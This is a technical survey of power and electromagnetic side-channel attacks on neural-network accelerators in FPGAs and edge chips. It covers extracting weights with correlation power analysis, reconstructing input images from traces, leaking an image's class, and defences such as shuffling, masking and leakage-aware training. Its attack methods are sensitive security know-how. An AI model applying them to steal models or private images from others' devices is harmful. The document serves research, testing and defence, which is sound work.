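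All three networks classified CIFAR-10 images and used 16-bit floating-point numbers. A "working copy" means one about as accurate as the original on new images. The table includes AES, a widely used cipher, for comparison.

| Target | Layers with weights | Weights | Traces without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 for the exact key |
| Small CNN | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 for a working copy, 150,000 not enough for an exact one |
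| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 for a working copy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 200,000 not enough for a working copy |

The networks' weights were harder to recover than the AES key partly because an attacker can work out the whole key from the first round of encryption, while a network uses new weights at every layer. The weights in the first layer of the small CNN were also easy to recover exactly.

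VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so the difference between them is probably due to depth. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with the number of layers. Within VGG-11, the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. If the number had kept doubling through the eleventh layer, the whole network would have taken about 256,000 traces, but it took 20,000. Depth makes extraction harder, but these results don't show how fast the difficulty grows in the deepest layers.

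The cost of computing also rises. The failed attack on ResNet-18 used about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than $5,000 at the quoted rental price.

### Less variety in deeper layers

An attacker can distinguish two candidate values for a weight only if some input makes them produce different numbers of flips. If the weight's input is always zero, every candidate leaves the running sum unchanged. The values reaching a classifier's deeper layers vary less than the original pixels, because a classifier is designed to discard information that doesn't affect the label. ReLU also turns many of these values into zeros.

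Earlier tests often missed this problem because they used random weights. When Qaiss and colleagues gave the small CNN random weights between −5 and 5, the values grew from layer to layer until they exceeded the largest 16-bit number. When they used the random weights that training normally starts from, the values shrank towards zero. In both cases, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth convolutional layer onwards, but it worked much deeper into the trained network. Random weights can therefore give misleading results, so testers should use trained ones.

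Input photographs gave fewer errors than random pixels in nearly every layer, probably because they produce more varied values deep in the network. An attacker can easily supply photographs.

Another remedy is to choose which position in the image to attack, since a convolution applies the same weight at many positions. Some positions may almost always give zero, while others give many different values. For each weight, Qaiss and colleagues chose the position with the largest number of distinct inputs. With 40,000 traces from VGG-11, the attack failed when it used one fixed position, but this method produced a copy that matched the original's 92.78% accuracy.

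In a fully connected layer, each weight has only one input, so the attacker can't choose a better position. If that input is zero for every image, the attacker can't recover the weight. The copy still works on those images because the missing weight doesn't affect the output for any of them.

### Rounding in floating-point sums

A 16-bit floating-point number keeps ten binary digits of its fraction, so the gap between neighbouring numbers widens as the numbers get larger. The gap is about 0.00024 between 0.25 and 0.5, and about 0.0078 between 8 and 16.

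Suppose an input of 1 meets a weight of either 0.25 or 0.25024, the next possible value. If the running sum is 0.125, the results are 0.375 and 0.37524, which have different bits. If the running sum is 8, the exact results are 8.25 and 8.25024, but the second rounds to 8.25. The two weights then cause the same bit flips, so they can't be told apart here even without noise.

Multiplication alone made neighbouring weights collide like this for about a quarter of the inputs. Addition raised the share to about half at the second weight in a filter, and the share approached 100% late in long filters because the running sum had grown. The widest filters in VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have 4,608 weights. To recover a weight late in such a filter exactly, the attacker needs one of the rare inputs for which neighbouring weights don't collide.

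Rounding also explains why an inexact copy can work so well. If two weights almost always lead to the same running sum, choosing the wrong one rarely changes the network's output.

The attacker also can't distinguish a filter's weights from the same weights with every sign reversed by counting bit flips. After ReLU, no input is negative, so reversing the sign of every weight reverses the sign of every running sum. In floating-point numbers this changes only the sign bit, and the change cancels out when the attacker counts the bits that flip between two sums. At the last layer, Qaiss and colleagues find the reversed weights by checking which class the copy keeps getting wrong on a few labelled images. In earlier layers, they compare how well each sign fits the next layer's traces.

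### What changes with integer arithmetic

FPGA accelerators commonly use 8-bit integers. Qaiss and colleagues leave integer arithmetic to future work but suggest that it may be easier to attack. The integer experiments and the way integer circuits add numbers partly answer whether it is.

The rounding problem largely disappears because an 18-bit or 32-bit register holds the exact running sum. With an input of 5, for example, weights of 22 and 23 always give sums that differ by 5. Rounding normally happens only once per layer, when the accelerator reduces the finished sum to 8 bits for the next layer. The sign problem should also be smaller, because changing an integer's sign usually changes many of its bits. Going from 4 to 5 flips one bit, while going from −4 to −5 flips three.

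The loss of variety affects both formats, because it comes from the trained network rather than the number format. It could be worse with 8-bit inputs, which can take at most 256 values. The factor-of-two problem also affects both formats.

Errors behave differently in floating-point and integer sums. In the floating-point simulation, after one weight was wrong by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running sums were correct again within a few additions. This limits the damage, but later additions then provide little evidence of the mistake, so going back to try another candidate is unlikely to help. An exact integer sum keeps the error, which is why a wrong first weight of 11 led to 23 and 36 in the experiment by Yoshida and colleagues, and why chain CPA could use the third weight to correct the first.

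Early layers are therefore probably easier to recover exactly in an integer network. A deep integer network is still not easy to extract, because the later layers supply little variety and the other arithmetic units add noise. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack on an edge device that has recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth in either format.

### The effect of noise

For the small CNN, Qaiss and colleagues added random noise to each flip count and measured how many traces a working copy then required:

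| Standard deviation of the noise, in bits | Traces for a working copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 |
| 4 | About 200,000 |
| 8 | About 400,000 |
| 16 | More than 800,000 |

They describe this growth as exponential, but doubling the noise from 4 to 8 bits only doubled the number of traces. The jump in traces between no noise and a little noise matters more, because it shows that noise-free trace counts are far too low for planning a real attack.

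To find a realistic noise level, they matched their simulation to an earlier physical attack on a GPU, which used 12.24 million traces. The best match was a standard deviation of 850 bits. At that level, CPA recovered only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of a trained EfficientNet-B0 and 1.74% in the second. The earlier attack did much better, recovering about 86% and 76% in the matched simulation. But it targeted random weights, and the attacker was given the correct earlier weights at each step instead of relying on recovered ones.

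That noise level may not apply to an FPGA. If the number of flips has a standard deviation of about two bits, as it would for random 16-bit values, noise of 850 bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 0.000006. The correlation of 0.79 that Brosch and colleagues measured on their single unit implies an SNR of about 1.7. The SNR of a real FPGA accelerator is probably between that of a busy GPU and that of a slowed research board with one active unit, so the tester should measure it before estimating how many traces an attack would take.

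### What a partial copy is worth

An attacker can fool a network without knowing every weight, and knowing just its structure makes for a better surrogate. In 2020, Hu and colleagues showed this on a GPU by inferring a network's layers from its memory traffic. Attacks using surrogates built from common public designs made the target give a chosen wrong label in 14.6–25.5% of attempts. Using surrogates with the stolen structure raised this rate by more than 50 percentage points.

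Approximate weights are even more useful. Qaiss and colleagues ran PGD on their copies of the small CNN and tested the resulting adversarial images on the original. They used a random start and 75 steps of 2/255, with an L-infinity budget of 5/255. Images made with a copy extracted from 5,000 noise-free traces worked about as well as those made with the original's own weights, and better than those made with a surrogate trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. If the chip leaked the number of 1 bits in each sum instead of the number of bit flips, the attack needed 20,000 traces to work as well.

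Other research suggests that small errors in the weights can ruin a copy. Horváth and colleagues added random errors to the weights of several networks. MobileNet, a compact CNN, stayed above 77.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 only if the correlation between the original and altered weights was higher than 0.9994. DenseNet-121 tolerated larger errors despite having many more layers, so depth isn't the only factor.

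The two results are compatible because the errors differ in kind. Random noise affects important and unimportant weights alike, whereas CPA without measurement noise mostly confuses weights that have nearly the same effect. With realistic noise, CPA would also produce larger errors, so the results of Horváth and colleagues may be the better guide. A tester should therefore measure the copy's accuracy directly rather than infer it from the share of weights recovered.

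Attackers can also use an extraction that fails partway through the network. The best guess normally has a much higher correlation than the other guesses, and this gap shrinks sharply in the layer where the attack fails. The attacker can keep the layers before that one, give the rest random weights, and train only those layers on labelled images.

Qaiss and colleagues tested this with all three networks, using up to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to bring each copy within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. When the attacker had recovered more layers, the copy needed fewer training images and adversarial examples made on it transferred better to the original. The transfer tests used the same PGD settings and took the median of three trained copies. With few layers recovered, the copy was little better than an ordinary surrogate.

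These experiments assume noise-free traces and an attacker who has images from the dataset the original network was built to classify. An attacker who buys a camera trained on private photographs might have to collect and label their own images. That would make each recovered layer more valuable, but the copy would be less accurate. A tester can measure what the leaked weights add by training a second surrogate with the same structure and images but no stolen weights, then comparing how often each surrogate's adversarial examples fool the camera.

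## Recovering the input image from leakage

An attacker who wants the weights can usually choose the images, but one who wants to steal an image from someone else's device has to infer unknown pixels while the weights stay fixed. The device may also process each image only once, so the attacker can't count on averaging thousands of traces.

Most of these attacks target the first convolutional layer because it works on the raw pixels, a few at a time, while later layers work on sums that mix many of them. Many accelerators use a line buffer, a small memory that holds the latest rows of the image and takes in one new pixel per clock cycle. With a 3 × 3 filter, the power used in one cycle depends on 12 pixels, the nine now under the filter and the three that have just left it. Twelve 8-bit pixels have about 8 × 10²⁸ possible combinations, far too many to test. But neighbouring cycles share most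 of their pixels, so the attacker can rule out guesses that disagree on the shared ones.

### Silhouettes and digits from an oscilloscope

In *I Know What You See* (2018), Wei, Luo and colleagues describe the first power attack that recovered an accelerator's input image. They ran a network with binary weights on a Spartan-6 FPGA board designed for side-channel research and recorded the FPGA's power consumption with an oscilloscope at 2.5 billion samples a second. Their attacker knows the first layer's structure and the image size but not the weights.

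The trace needs cleaning first, because the supply circuit spreads each cycle's power over the following cycles. Wei and colleagues filter out noise above 60 MHz, align the trace with the clock, and fit the curve of a charging and discharging capacitor to each cycle. If one cycle adds 8 units of power while it runs, 2 units to the next cycle and 1 to the one after, they assign all 11 units to the first cycle and subtract the 2 and the 1 from the later ones.

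A passive attacker, who can only record power consumption, uses the power in each cycle to find the image's background. When the filter slides across a plain black area, the old and new pixels are identical, so few bits flip and the power is low. The attacker counts how many cycles fall at each power level, sets a threshold where the count drops most sharply, and marks the pixels processed in cycles below it as background. The remaining pixels form the object's silhouette. This method needs only one trace, but it requires a large, plain background, as in some ultrasound and X-ray images.

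On MNIST digits, the passive attack classified 86.2% of pixels correctly as background or digit. This figure overstates the attack's success, because most of each image is background. When Wei and colleagues set the threshold far too high, the digits became much harder to recognise, but accuracy fell only to 83.3%. With a 5 × 5 filter, accuracy was 74.6%, because one bright pixel under the filter can make the dark pixels around it look like part of the digit. The recovered digits were too thick, and many looked like eights.

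An active attacker can run images on the device before the victim uses it, and builds a table that links power to pixel values:

1. Run known images with nine different filters. For every cycle, store the 12 pixels and the nine power values they produced.
2. Record the victim's image with the same nine filters. For every cycle, look up all the stored pixel groups with similar power values, about 1,600 on average.
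3. Choose one group per cycle so that overlapping groups agree as closely as possible on the pixels they share, and average any remaining differences.

Wei and colleagues built the table from 300 digits and tested it on 200 others. To judge the results, they gave the recovered digits to a separate network that correctly labels 99.2% of normal MNIST images. It recognised 89.8% of the digits recovered with a 3 × 3 filter and 79% of those recovered with a 5 × 5 filter. For the passive attack, the figures were 81.6% and 64.6%.

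The "up to 89%" in the paper's abstract is therefore the share of recovered digits that a second network labelled correctly, not the share of pixels recovered. Guessing would score 10%, and a digit with the right overall shape can be labelled correctly even if its strokes are wrong. Recovering the overall shape is enough to steal a number, but not to read a scan in which a small spot matters. The test was also easy because MNIST pixels are mostly pure black or white, the table came from similar digits, and the attacker practised on the victim's own FPGA. With 200 images, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

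Wei and colleagues also used the table of digits on one mammogram and recovered the outline of the breast and its gradual brightening towards the centre. This suggests that the method isn't limited to digits, though one image is weak evidence.

Their pixel errors are probably understated. They report an average error of 1.65 grey levels, or 2.98 without the third step, and describe both results as close to the original. Without that step, the second network recognised only 15% of the digits, but an average error of 2.98 levels is equivalent to turning about nine of the 784 pixels from black to white, which shouldn't make a digit unreadable. They probably divided the L2 distance between the two images by the number of pixels. If so, the root-mean-square errors, which are a better guide to the typical error, were about 46 and 83 levels, compared with about 85 for a completely black image.

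### On-chip sensors and generative networks

In 2021, Moini, Tian and colleagues replaced the oscilloscope with time-to-digital converters (TDCs) on the victim's FPGA and again recovered MNIST digits from a network with binary weights (*Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in FPGAs*). Their best recovered image had a normalised cross-correlation of 75% with the original, where 100% means the same pattern of light and dark. This best case is weak evidence of how well the attack recovers a typical image. Etim and colleagues add that binary weights produce unusually distinct power signatures, and that the victim's clock in this attack ran at only 1–5 MHz.

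*Power2Picture* (2023), which Meyers co-wrote and reprints in a doctoral thesis, replaced the lookup table with a generative network that produces an image from a power trace. Training penalises errors in pixel values and, to help reproduce edges, errors in the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. The victim was a small CNN built with FINN, running at 50 MHz with five TDCs beside it. The attacker trained the generator on one board and attacked a second board with a recompiled design. Each test used 10,000 images that were not in the generator's training data.

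The table shows how many images a classifier recognised before and after recovery, using the better of two ways of training the generator:

| Victim | Originals recognised | Recovered images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| PYNQ-Z1 board, digits, 25 °C | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| Same, 0 °C | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Same, 70 °C | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| PYNQ-Z1, digits, victim retrained with new weights | 98.9% | 92.9% |
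| PYNQ-Z1, pictures of clothing | 88.0% | 65.0% |
| ZCU104 board, digits | 98.9% | 55.1% |
| ZCU104, digits, attack on the training board | 98.9% | 73.0% |

Temperature hardly affected the attack's result, and new weights lowered it by only a few points. The larger ZCU104 was much harder to attack, probably because its voltage varied less. On that board, using the same unit for training and attack raised the result by 18 points, so a tester should always use separate units for the two steps. The reported pixel error of 28–34 grey levels is probably on a different scale from Wei and colleagues' 1.65, so the gap may not mean that the recovered images were worse.

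Unlike the lookup table, a generative network also doesn't need a line buffer. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used a generative network to reconstruct images from the electromagnetic emissions of Google's Coral Edge TPU, a commercial chip that isn't an FPGA.

### Colour photographs

Etim and colleagues report the first attack to use on-chip sensors to reconstruct ImageNet photographs in colour and at full size. The victim processed the photographs at 224 × 224 pixels. If the accelerator processes red, green and blue one after another, the attacker records a trace for each and recovers the colours directly. If it processes all three together, the attacker recovers only a grey image and colours it with a publicly available model. In both cases the attacker then enlarges the result to the photograph's original size.

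Etim and colleagues call this a proof of concept and acknowledge that the conditions favoured the attack. The victim circuit computed one filter of the first layer, with no other layers or users on the chip. They amplified its signal and slowed it to 25 MHz. The sensor could record only half an image at a time, so the victim had to process the same image twice. Recording each image took about 33 minutes, and they tested this attack on only five photographs.

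The 50 MHz sensor took about 42 readings for each output pixel. On an accelerator that finishes one pixel per cycle at 300 MHz, the same sensor would take one reading for every six pixels. The published images are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could recover from a product running at full speed.

Etim and colleagues made two comparisons to separate recovered information from invented detail. Both use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses pixel error in decibels, with higher values for smaller errors. The attack recovers 222 × 222 pixels, so they first shrank the original photographs to that size and enlarged them again. These copies averaged 28.25 dB (a typical error of about 10 grey levels), the most they could expect from any reconstruction at that resolution. The attack averaged 14.40 dB (about 49 grey levels).

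The second comparison measured the effect of the colouring model by scoring the grey reconstructions against the colour originals before and after colouring. On average, colouring lowered the PSNR by 0.04 dB and left a measure of structural similarity unchanged. It made both measures worse on three of the five photographs. The added colours look plausible but are essentially invented. Separate traces for the three channels recovered some real colour, and on one photograph they raised the PSNR from about 18 to 20 dB.

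For comparison, a plain mid-grey rectangle would score 10.8 dB against a photograph whose brightness values were spread evenly from black to white. The attack's average isn't far above that, and one photograph's reconstructions scored only about 9 dB. However, PSNR also falls when the overall brightness is wrong, so the attack may have recovered shapes better than these scores indicate. In tests with simple patterns, it recovered coarse checkerboards clearly, but fine ones had visible errors and smooth gradients turned into bands.

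This attack assumes that power rises with brightness, which Etim and colleagues consider optimistic. Power follows a pixel's bits more closely than its brightness, and similar brightness values can have very different bits. For example, 127 has seven 1 bits and 128 has one. Their second attack therefore estimates the number of 1 bits in each pixel and classifies the resulting map with a network trained on such maps.

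With exact bit counts calculated in software, the best network classified 74.2% of 50,000 photographs correctly. With maps recovered from real traces, the same network got two out of nine right, and another network did best, with four. Every network failed on the three low-contrast photographs. The 74.2% shows how much exact bit counts would reveal, so it isn't the attack's success rate.

### Learning only the category

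An attacker can seriously breach a patient's privacy without recovering the image, for example by learning that a scan belongs to the class "malignant". *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks* (Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues, 2026) calls it semantic leakage when a side channel reveals a high-level property of the input, such as its class. The paper cites an earlier software example in which a network's running time on an ordinary processor depended on the image's class, mainly because max pooling took longer for some data.

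Liu and colleagues used FINN to put a CNN for CIFAR-10 images on a ZCU104 board and held an electromagnetic probe near capacitors on the back. They recorded one trace for each of 10,000 images, trained and tuned a classifier on 90% of the traces, and tested it on the rest. With FINN's automatic settings, it classified 43.8% of the test traces correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The digit attacks achieved much higher rates, but CIFAR-10 photographs vary far more than digits.

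They then changed the folding, which determines how far the layers share arithmetic units:

| Folding | Correct category | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.2% | 3,144 |
| Medium | 39.2% | 1,531 |
| High | 26.6% | 241 |

High folding nearly halved the attacker's accuracy but made the accelerator 13 times slower. Part of the drop may come from the attack itself, because slower designs produce longer traces, and a classifier is harder to train on the same number of traces when each one is longer. Trace length ranged from about 500,000 to 5 million samples across the experiments. The tester should therefore repeat the attack with more traces, or with only the part of each trace that covers the first layers, before attributing the drop to the design.

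The choice of FPGA components mattered less. The attacker scored 34.6% against the design that built both the arithmetic and the weight memory from lookup tables, and 38.1–39.6% against the three designs with dedicated multipliers or memory blocks. With about 1,000 test traces, each figure has a margin of error of three percentage points, so the difference is weak evidence that lookup tables leak less.

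A classifier trained on one of these four designs was only about 10% to 15% accurate on the others. This offers little protection by itself, because another classifier identified with 100% accuracy which of the four designs was running. An attacker who can build copies of the designs could therefore identify the one in use and then choose the matching classifier.

### Testing for invented detail

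A generator trained only on digits tends to draw something like a digit, whatever the trace contains. This raises recognition scores even when the details are wrong. Meyers reports a possible example from a related attack that reconstructs spoken words from a speech-recognition accelerator. In one test on the ZCU104, sharpening the recovered recordings with a diffusion model raised the share of recognised words from 55.9% to 62.7%, but also raised the squared error by 15%. However, structural similarity to the original improved from 0.73 to 0.76, so it isn't clear how much of the added detail was invented.

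The same work shows how much a generator can depend on its training data. In seven runs, the attackers left five of the 35 words out of the training data but tested on all of them. The average recognition rate was 74.4%, compared with about 81% when the training included every word. If the rate for the included words stayed at 81%, the rate for the omitted words was only about 35%. That is still well above the 3% expected from guessing, so the traces do contain information about the omitted words.

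A tester can measure this effect with uninformative traces:

1. Reconstruct a set of new images, each from its own trace.
2. Swap the traces at random between the images and run the same generator again. Compare each result with the image it was supposed to show. Swapped traces are better than random noise, which may make the generator fail simply because it has never seen such a signal.
3. Train a second generator on randomly swapped pairs of traces and images. It can't learn anything useful from the traces, so with a squared-error loss it should end up drawing roughly the average training image every time.
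4. For each test image, also score the average training image of the correct class. This is what an attacker could draw after learning only the category.

A test on handwritten digits might give these results:

| Picture compared with the original | Recognised | Root-mean-square error, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from its own trace | 95% | 45 |
| Reconstruction from a swapped trace | 10% | 90 |
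| Average of all digits | 10% | 66 |
| Average of the correct digit | 100% | 57 |

The reconstructions have a smaller error than the average image of the correct digit, so in this example the traces revealed something about the person's handwriting as well as the digit. If their error had been 57 or more, the 95% recognition rate would be evidence only of semantic leakage. A tester couldn't tell these cases apart from the recognition rate alone, because the average image scores highest on it.

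Pixel errors can be misleading when a reconstruction is slightly shifted or too dark, so it helps to add a matching test. Participants see a reconstruction with 20 originals from the same class and pick the one they think it came from. Someone guessing would be right 5% of the time and would get ten or more correct answers in 100 independent trials less than 3% of the time, so a score that high is good evidence that the trace identifies the particular image.

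## Protecting an accelerator and testing the protection

A defence against side-channel attacks can keep attackers away from the signal, weaken the signal, or break the link between the signal and the secret. Keeping attackers away usually requires the fewest resources, but it doesn't help once an attacker can measure the chip. Masking, which breaks the link, still works when the attacker has a probe on the board, but it can make the circuit several times larger.

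### Keeping attackers away

Giving each FPGA to one user at a time, as Amazon does, stops a stranger from placing a voltage sensor beside the victim's circuit. It doesn't help if a dishonest supplier has hidden a sensor in part of the victim's own design, so the design's owner should also screen it before loading it. Screening is difficult because sensors use ordinary components. A simple ring oscillator is easy to spot, but a time-to-digital converter (TDC) looks much like an adder, and a routing delay sensor is mostly wiring. Finding no known sensor circuits is therefore weak evidence that the design contains no sensor.

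Mohammadi and colleagues list three protections that are common in military and industrial products: metal enclosures, absorbing materials and filters that smooth the power supply. These may stop an insider who has a few minutes with a probe. But the maker of a camera can't control who holds it, and an owner can open the enclosure and remove the filter.

Encrypting the external memory stops an attacker from copying the weights off the bus, but it leaves the addresses visible. The earlier attack by Hua and colleagues recovered a network's structure from those addresses alone. It also recovered information about the weights from accelerators that reduce memory traffic by not storing zeros. The attacker sets every pixel except one to zero, so that an output is ReLU(wx + b), where x is the remaining pixel, w is its weight and b is the bias. The attacker then searches for the value of x at which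 the accelerator starts to store this output, which takes about eight runs if each run halves the range. If that value is about 40, then 40w + b ≈ 0, so the weight is about one fortieth of the bias, with the opposite sign. Storing every output, including the zeros, would stop this part of the attack but lose the reduction in memory traffic.

A designer can conceal the addresses by randomising the order of memory accesses or adding dummy ones, which slows the accelerator. A network that fits entirely on the chip avoids the problem, but VGG-16 would need 138 megabytes of on-chip memory even with 8-bit weights.

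None of these measures affects the chip's power use, so power analysis still works once the chip has decrypted the weights. Computing directly on encrypted data would remove this weakness, but Etim and colleagues leave it out of their study because it takes so much computation.

### Weakening the signal

Defences that make the signal fainter or harder to align are called hiding. The simplest is to add noise, for example with ring oscillators that switch at random. When this noise is much larger than the signal, doubling its standard deviation means the attacker must record four times as many traces. The added noise uses extra energy on every run, and an attacker who owns the device needs only more time to collect the extra traces.

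Shuffling randomizes the order of a layer's multiplications on each run. In a neuron with 784 inputs, a given multiplication falls at a given moment in one run out of 784 on average. This divides the correlation at that moment by 784, so a simple attack needs 784², or about 615,000, times as many traces as it would without shuffling. A better attack adds up the power over all 784 moments, which always include the target multiplication. The other 783 multiplications add noise, and this attack needs only about 784 times as many traces.

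*BlackJack* (2023) reports that shuffling hardware added only 0.56% to the running time and 2.46% to the area of a small ARM system. But the circuit that generates the random order can also leak information, and an attacker who recovers the order can undo the shuffle. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) therefore presents a side-channel-resistant version of Fisher–Yates, the standard shuffling algorithm.

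Shuffling the multiplications also doesn't hide how long an activation function takes, which can reveal which function is used. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) adds random delays to hide this timing. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) puts the overhead of such delays at 2.8–11% for one large layer of VGG-19. Later work found that the delays alone don't stop a template attack. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) instead makes ReLU and four other functions take exactly 108 clock cycles each, which removes the differences in timing but not in power.

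More parallel work can also hide individual weights if the units share an input. Zhu, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization*, turned this into a defence. Their circuit takes one input value at a time and multiplies it by weights from several filters at once. They built the first convolutional layer of three networks on a PYNQ-Z2 board and attacked its 8-bit weights:

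| Design | Average attack success | Average rank of the correct weight among 256 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Original layout, all three networks | Over 96% | Below 1.5 |
| Channel-parallel, LeNet-5 | About 24% | Above 45 |
| Channel-parallel, VGG-16 and MobileNet | Below 4.5% | 100–130 |

Random guessing would give an average rank of 128.5, so the attack revealed very little about VGG-16 and MobileNet. LeNet-5 was easier to attack, probably because only six of its filters ran in parallel, compared with 8 to 32 for the other two. This fits Brosch and colleagues' finding that their attack failed once eight units shared an input.

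The evidence is still limited. Zhu and colleagues report no attack designed for the new layout, such as one that uses a local electromagnetic probe to isolate a few units. They say the design can save 83.64% of resources or improve timing by 83.01%, but they don't make the baseline clear. The layout might also make input images easier to steal, since all the units now react to the same pixel at the same time.

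### Training a network to leak less

Weights affect power use, so training can look for weights that classify well and leak little. The obstacle is that training needs gradients, and nobody can calculate a gradient through a physical chip. Meyers describes a method that gets around this:

1. Run many combinations of images and weights on the FPGA, and record a trace for each.
2. Train a second network to predict the trace from the image and the weights. This network does have gradients.
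3. Train the classifier with two goals. It should label images correctly, and its predicted trace should be the same for every image.

The test repeated the Power2Picture attack, which reconstructs handwritten digits from TDC readings. On the ordinary accelerator, a classifier recognised 65.75% of the recovered digits. This fell to 38.70% when the accelerator loaded its weights during the run instead of storing them as constants, because the moving weights hid part of the signal. Training against leakage reduced it further to 22.07%, compared with 10% for guessing. The training lowered the network's accuracy by less than 1% and needed no extra hardware.

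Meyers shows that someone who controls a network's training can choose weights that reveal its output labels through its power use, without modifying the hardware. A company that buys trained weights should therefore repeat its leakage tests whenever the weights change.

### Masking

Masking splits a value into random shares and computes on each share separately. Take 8-bit arithmetic that wraps round at 256. To split 50, the circuit draws a random number, say 201, and subtracts it from 50, which gives −151, or 105 after wrapping. It splits 30 in the same way and adds the shares in two separate columns:

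| Value | First share | Second share | Shares added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 201 | 105 | 50 |
| 30 | 77 | 209 | 30 |
| 50 + 30 | 22 | 58 | 80 |

No register ever holds 50, 30 or 80. The next run uses new random numbers, so every share changes even if the inputs and weights stay the same. An attacker who predicts the bit flips for a running sum of 80 finds no correlation. Masking also works for multiplication by a weight, because the circuit can multiply each share by that weight. A masked convolution therefore takes about twice the work.

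ReLU is much harder because it depends on whether the sum is negative, and neither share alone reveals this. Shares of 22 and 58 add up to 80, but shares of 22 and 154 add up to 176, which represents −80 in signed 8-bit arithmetic. Adding the shares directly would reveal the sign but also expose the secret, so the circuit has to compute the sign from the carries, one bit at a time, while keeping every carry masked. It then needs another masked step to select either the sum or zero.

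*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019) presented the first masked neural network accelerator. It ran a binarised network for MNIST digits, whose activation function needs only the sign. A chain of 19 lookup tables, each using a fresh random bit, calculated the carries. The design leaked because its adders used ordinary subtraction, which doesn't wrap round. Subtracting a random number from 0 to 255 gives a negative result 21% of the time if the pixel is 200, but 80% of the time if it is 50, so the sign bit leaks information about the pixel. Dubey and colleagues protected this bit with balanced logic, which switches a complementary bit alongside it to keep power use steady, but the leak was still detectable after about 40,000 traces.

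In *BoMaNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) masked every step. They split single bits into shares with XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and rebuilt the adder from XOR and AND gates. XOR gates can process each share alone, but AND gates have to mix shares and need fresh random bits to do so safely, about 60 for a 20-bit addition. An AND gate also briefly exposes a secret bit if its partial results meet before the random bit arrives, so the design adds registers to make the signals arrive together.

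| Masked design | Unprotected version | Added cost | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MaskedNet* | Up to 1,024 additions at once, 3,192 cycles per image | 2.7 times the lookup tables, 2.3 times the cycles | Ordinary attack fails with 100,000 traces |
| *BoMaNet* | One adder, 2.8 million cycles per image | 5.9 times the area, 3.5% more time | No leak in a t-test with 2 million traces |
| Later design with modular arithmetic | Binarised network | 42.6% fewer lookup tables and 34.2% fewer flip-flops than earlier masked designs | No leak found with up to 1 million traces |

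The abstract of *MaskedNet* gives a factor of 2.8 for latency and 2.3 for area, but the measured cycles and lookup tables suggest that it swaps the two. The 3.5% latency overhead for *BoMaNet* is relative to an unprotected version that was already almost 900 times slower per image than that of *MaskedNet*, though the networks were similar in size. Masking can also increase energy use. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure* cites a masked accelerator with 64% more area and an energy overhead of 5.5 times.

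Recent work still concentrates on the activation function and on ArgMax, the final step that picks the highest score. *ARMOR* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) masks both in software and reports a 42% improvement in performance over earlier software masking. The network was again binarised, as are those in the table's FPGA designs, so the overheads in the table are only a rough guide to masking an 8-bit CNN.

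### Attacks that combine the shares

Masking with two shares hides the average of the signal but not its spread. Suppose a chip processes both shares of one secret bit at the same time:

| Secret bit | Possible shares | Number of 1 bits | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | Always 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a second-order attack, the attacker exploits this difference by subtracting the average from each trace, squaring the result, and running the usual correlation attack. This succeeded against *MaskedNet* with about 3,700 traces. Dubey and colleagues take this as proof that 100,000 traces were enough to test the ordinary attack. It also means that a slightly more sophisticated attacker can defeat the design with less than 4% of that number, at least on their low-noise board.

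Masking works better on a noisy chip, which is a good reason to combine it with hiding. Once noise dominates, doubling its standard deviation multiplies the traces needed by about four for an ordinary attack and about 16 for a second-order one. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) adds shuffling to a masked design for this purpose. Splitting each value into three or more shares also helps but adds more overhead.

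### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Software defences against evasion often fail against adaptive attacks, and so do hardware defences. Etim and colleagues tested a defence against their own attack, which identifies an image's category from the number of 1 bits in each pixel. The defence uses a fixed table to replace every pixel value with one that has a different number of 1 bits and differs from the original by at most 30, 60 or 90 grey levels.

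They first tried it with real traces from six images. Without the defence, seven trained attack networks gave the correct label in 16 of 42 cases. With it, they managed only six. This small test made the defence look strong, but a software test on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with exact bit counts, did not. The table gives the percentage of correct labels:

| Network | Victim, no defence | Victim, budget 30 | Victim, budget 90 | Attacker, budget 90 | Retrained attacker, budget 90 |
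|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 28.5 | 2.4 | 52.9 | 54.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 23.5 | 45.5 | 56.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.1 | 73.2 | 49.8 | 66.6 | 71.5 |

At a budget of 30, the VGG-19 attacker lost only three percentage points, from 63.6% to 60.6%, while the victim lost 44. This is because the substitution rule favours large changes in brightness relative to the change in the number of 1 bits. With a budget of 30, it replaces 100, which has three 1 bits, with 130, which has two. The victim's input changes by 30 brightness levels, but the bit count available to the attacker changes by only one. Replacing 100 with 95 would have changed the count by three and the brightness by only five levels.

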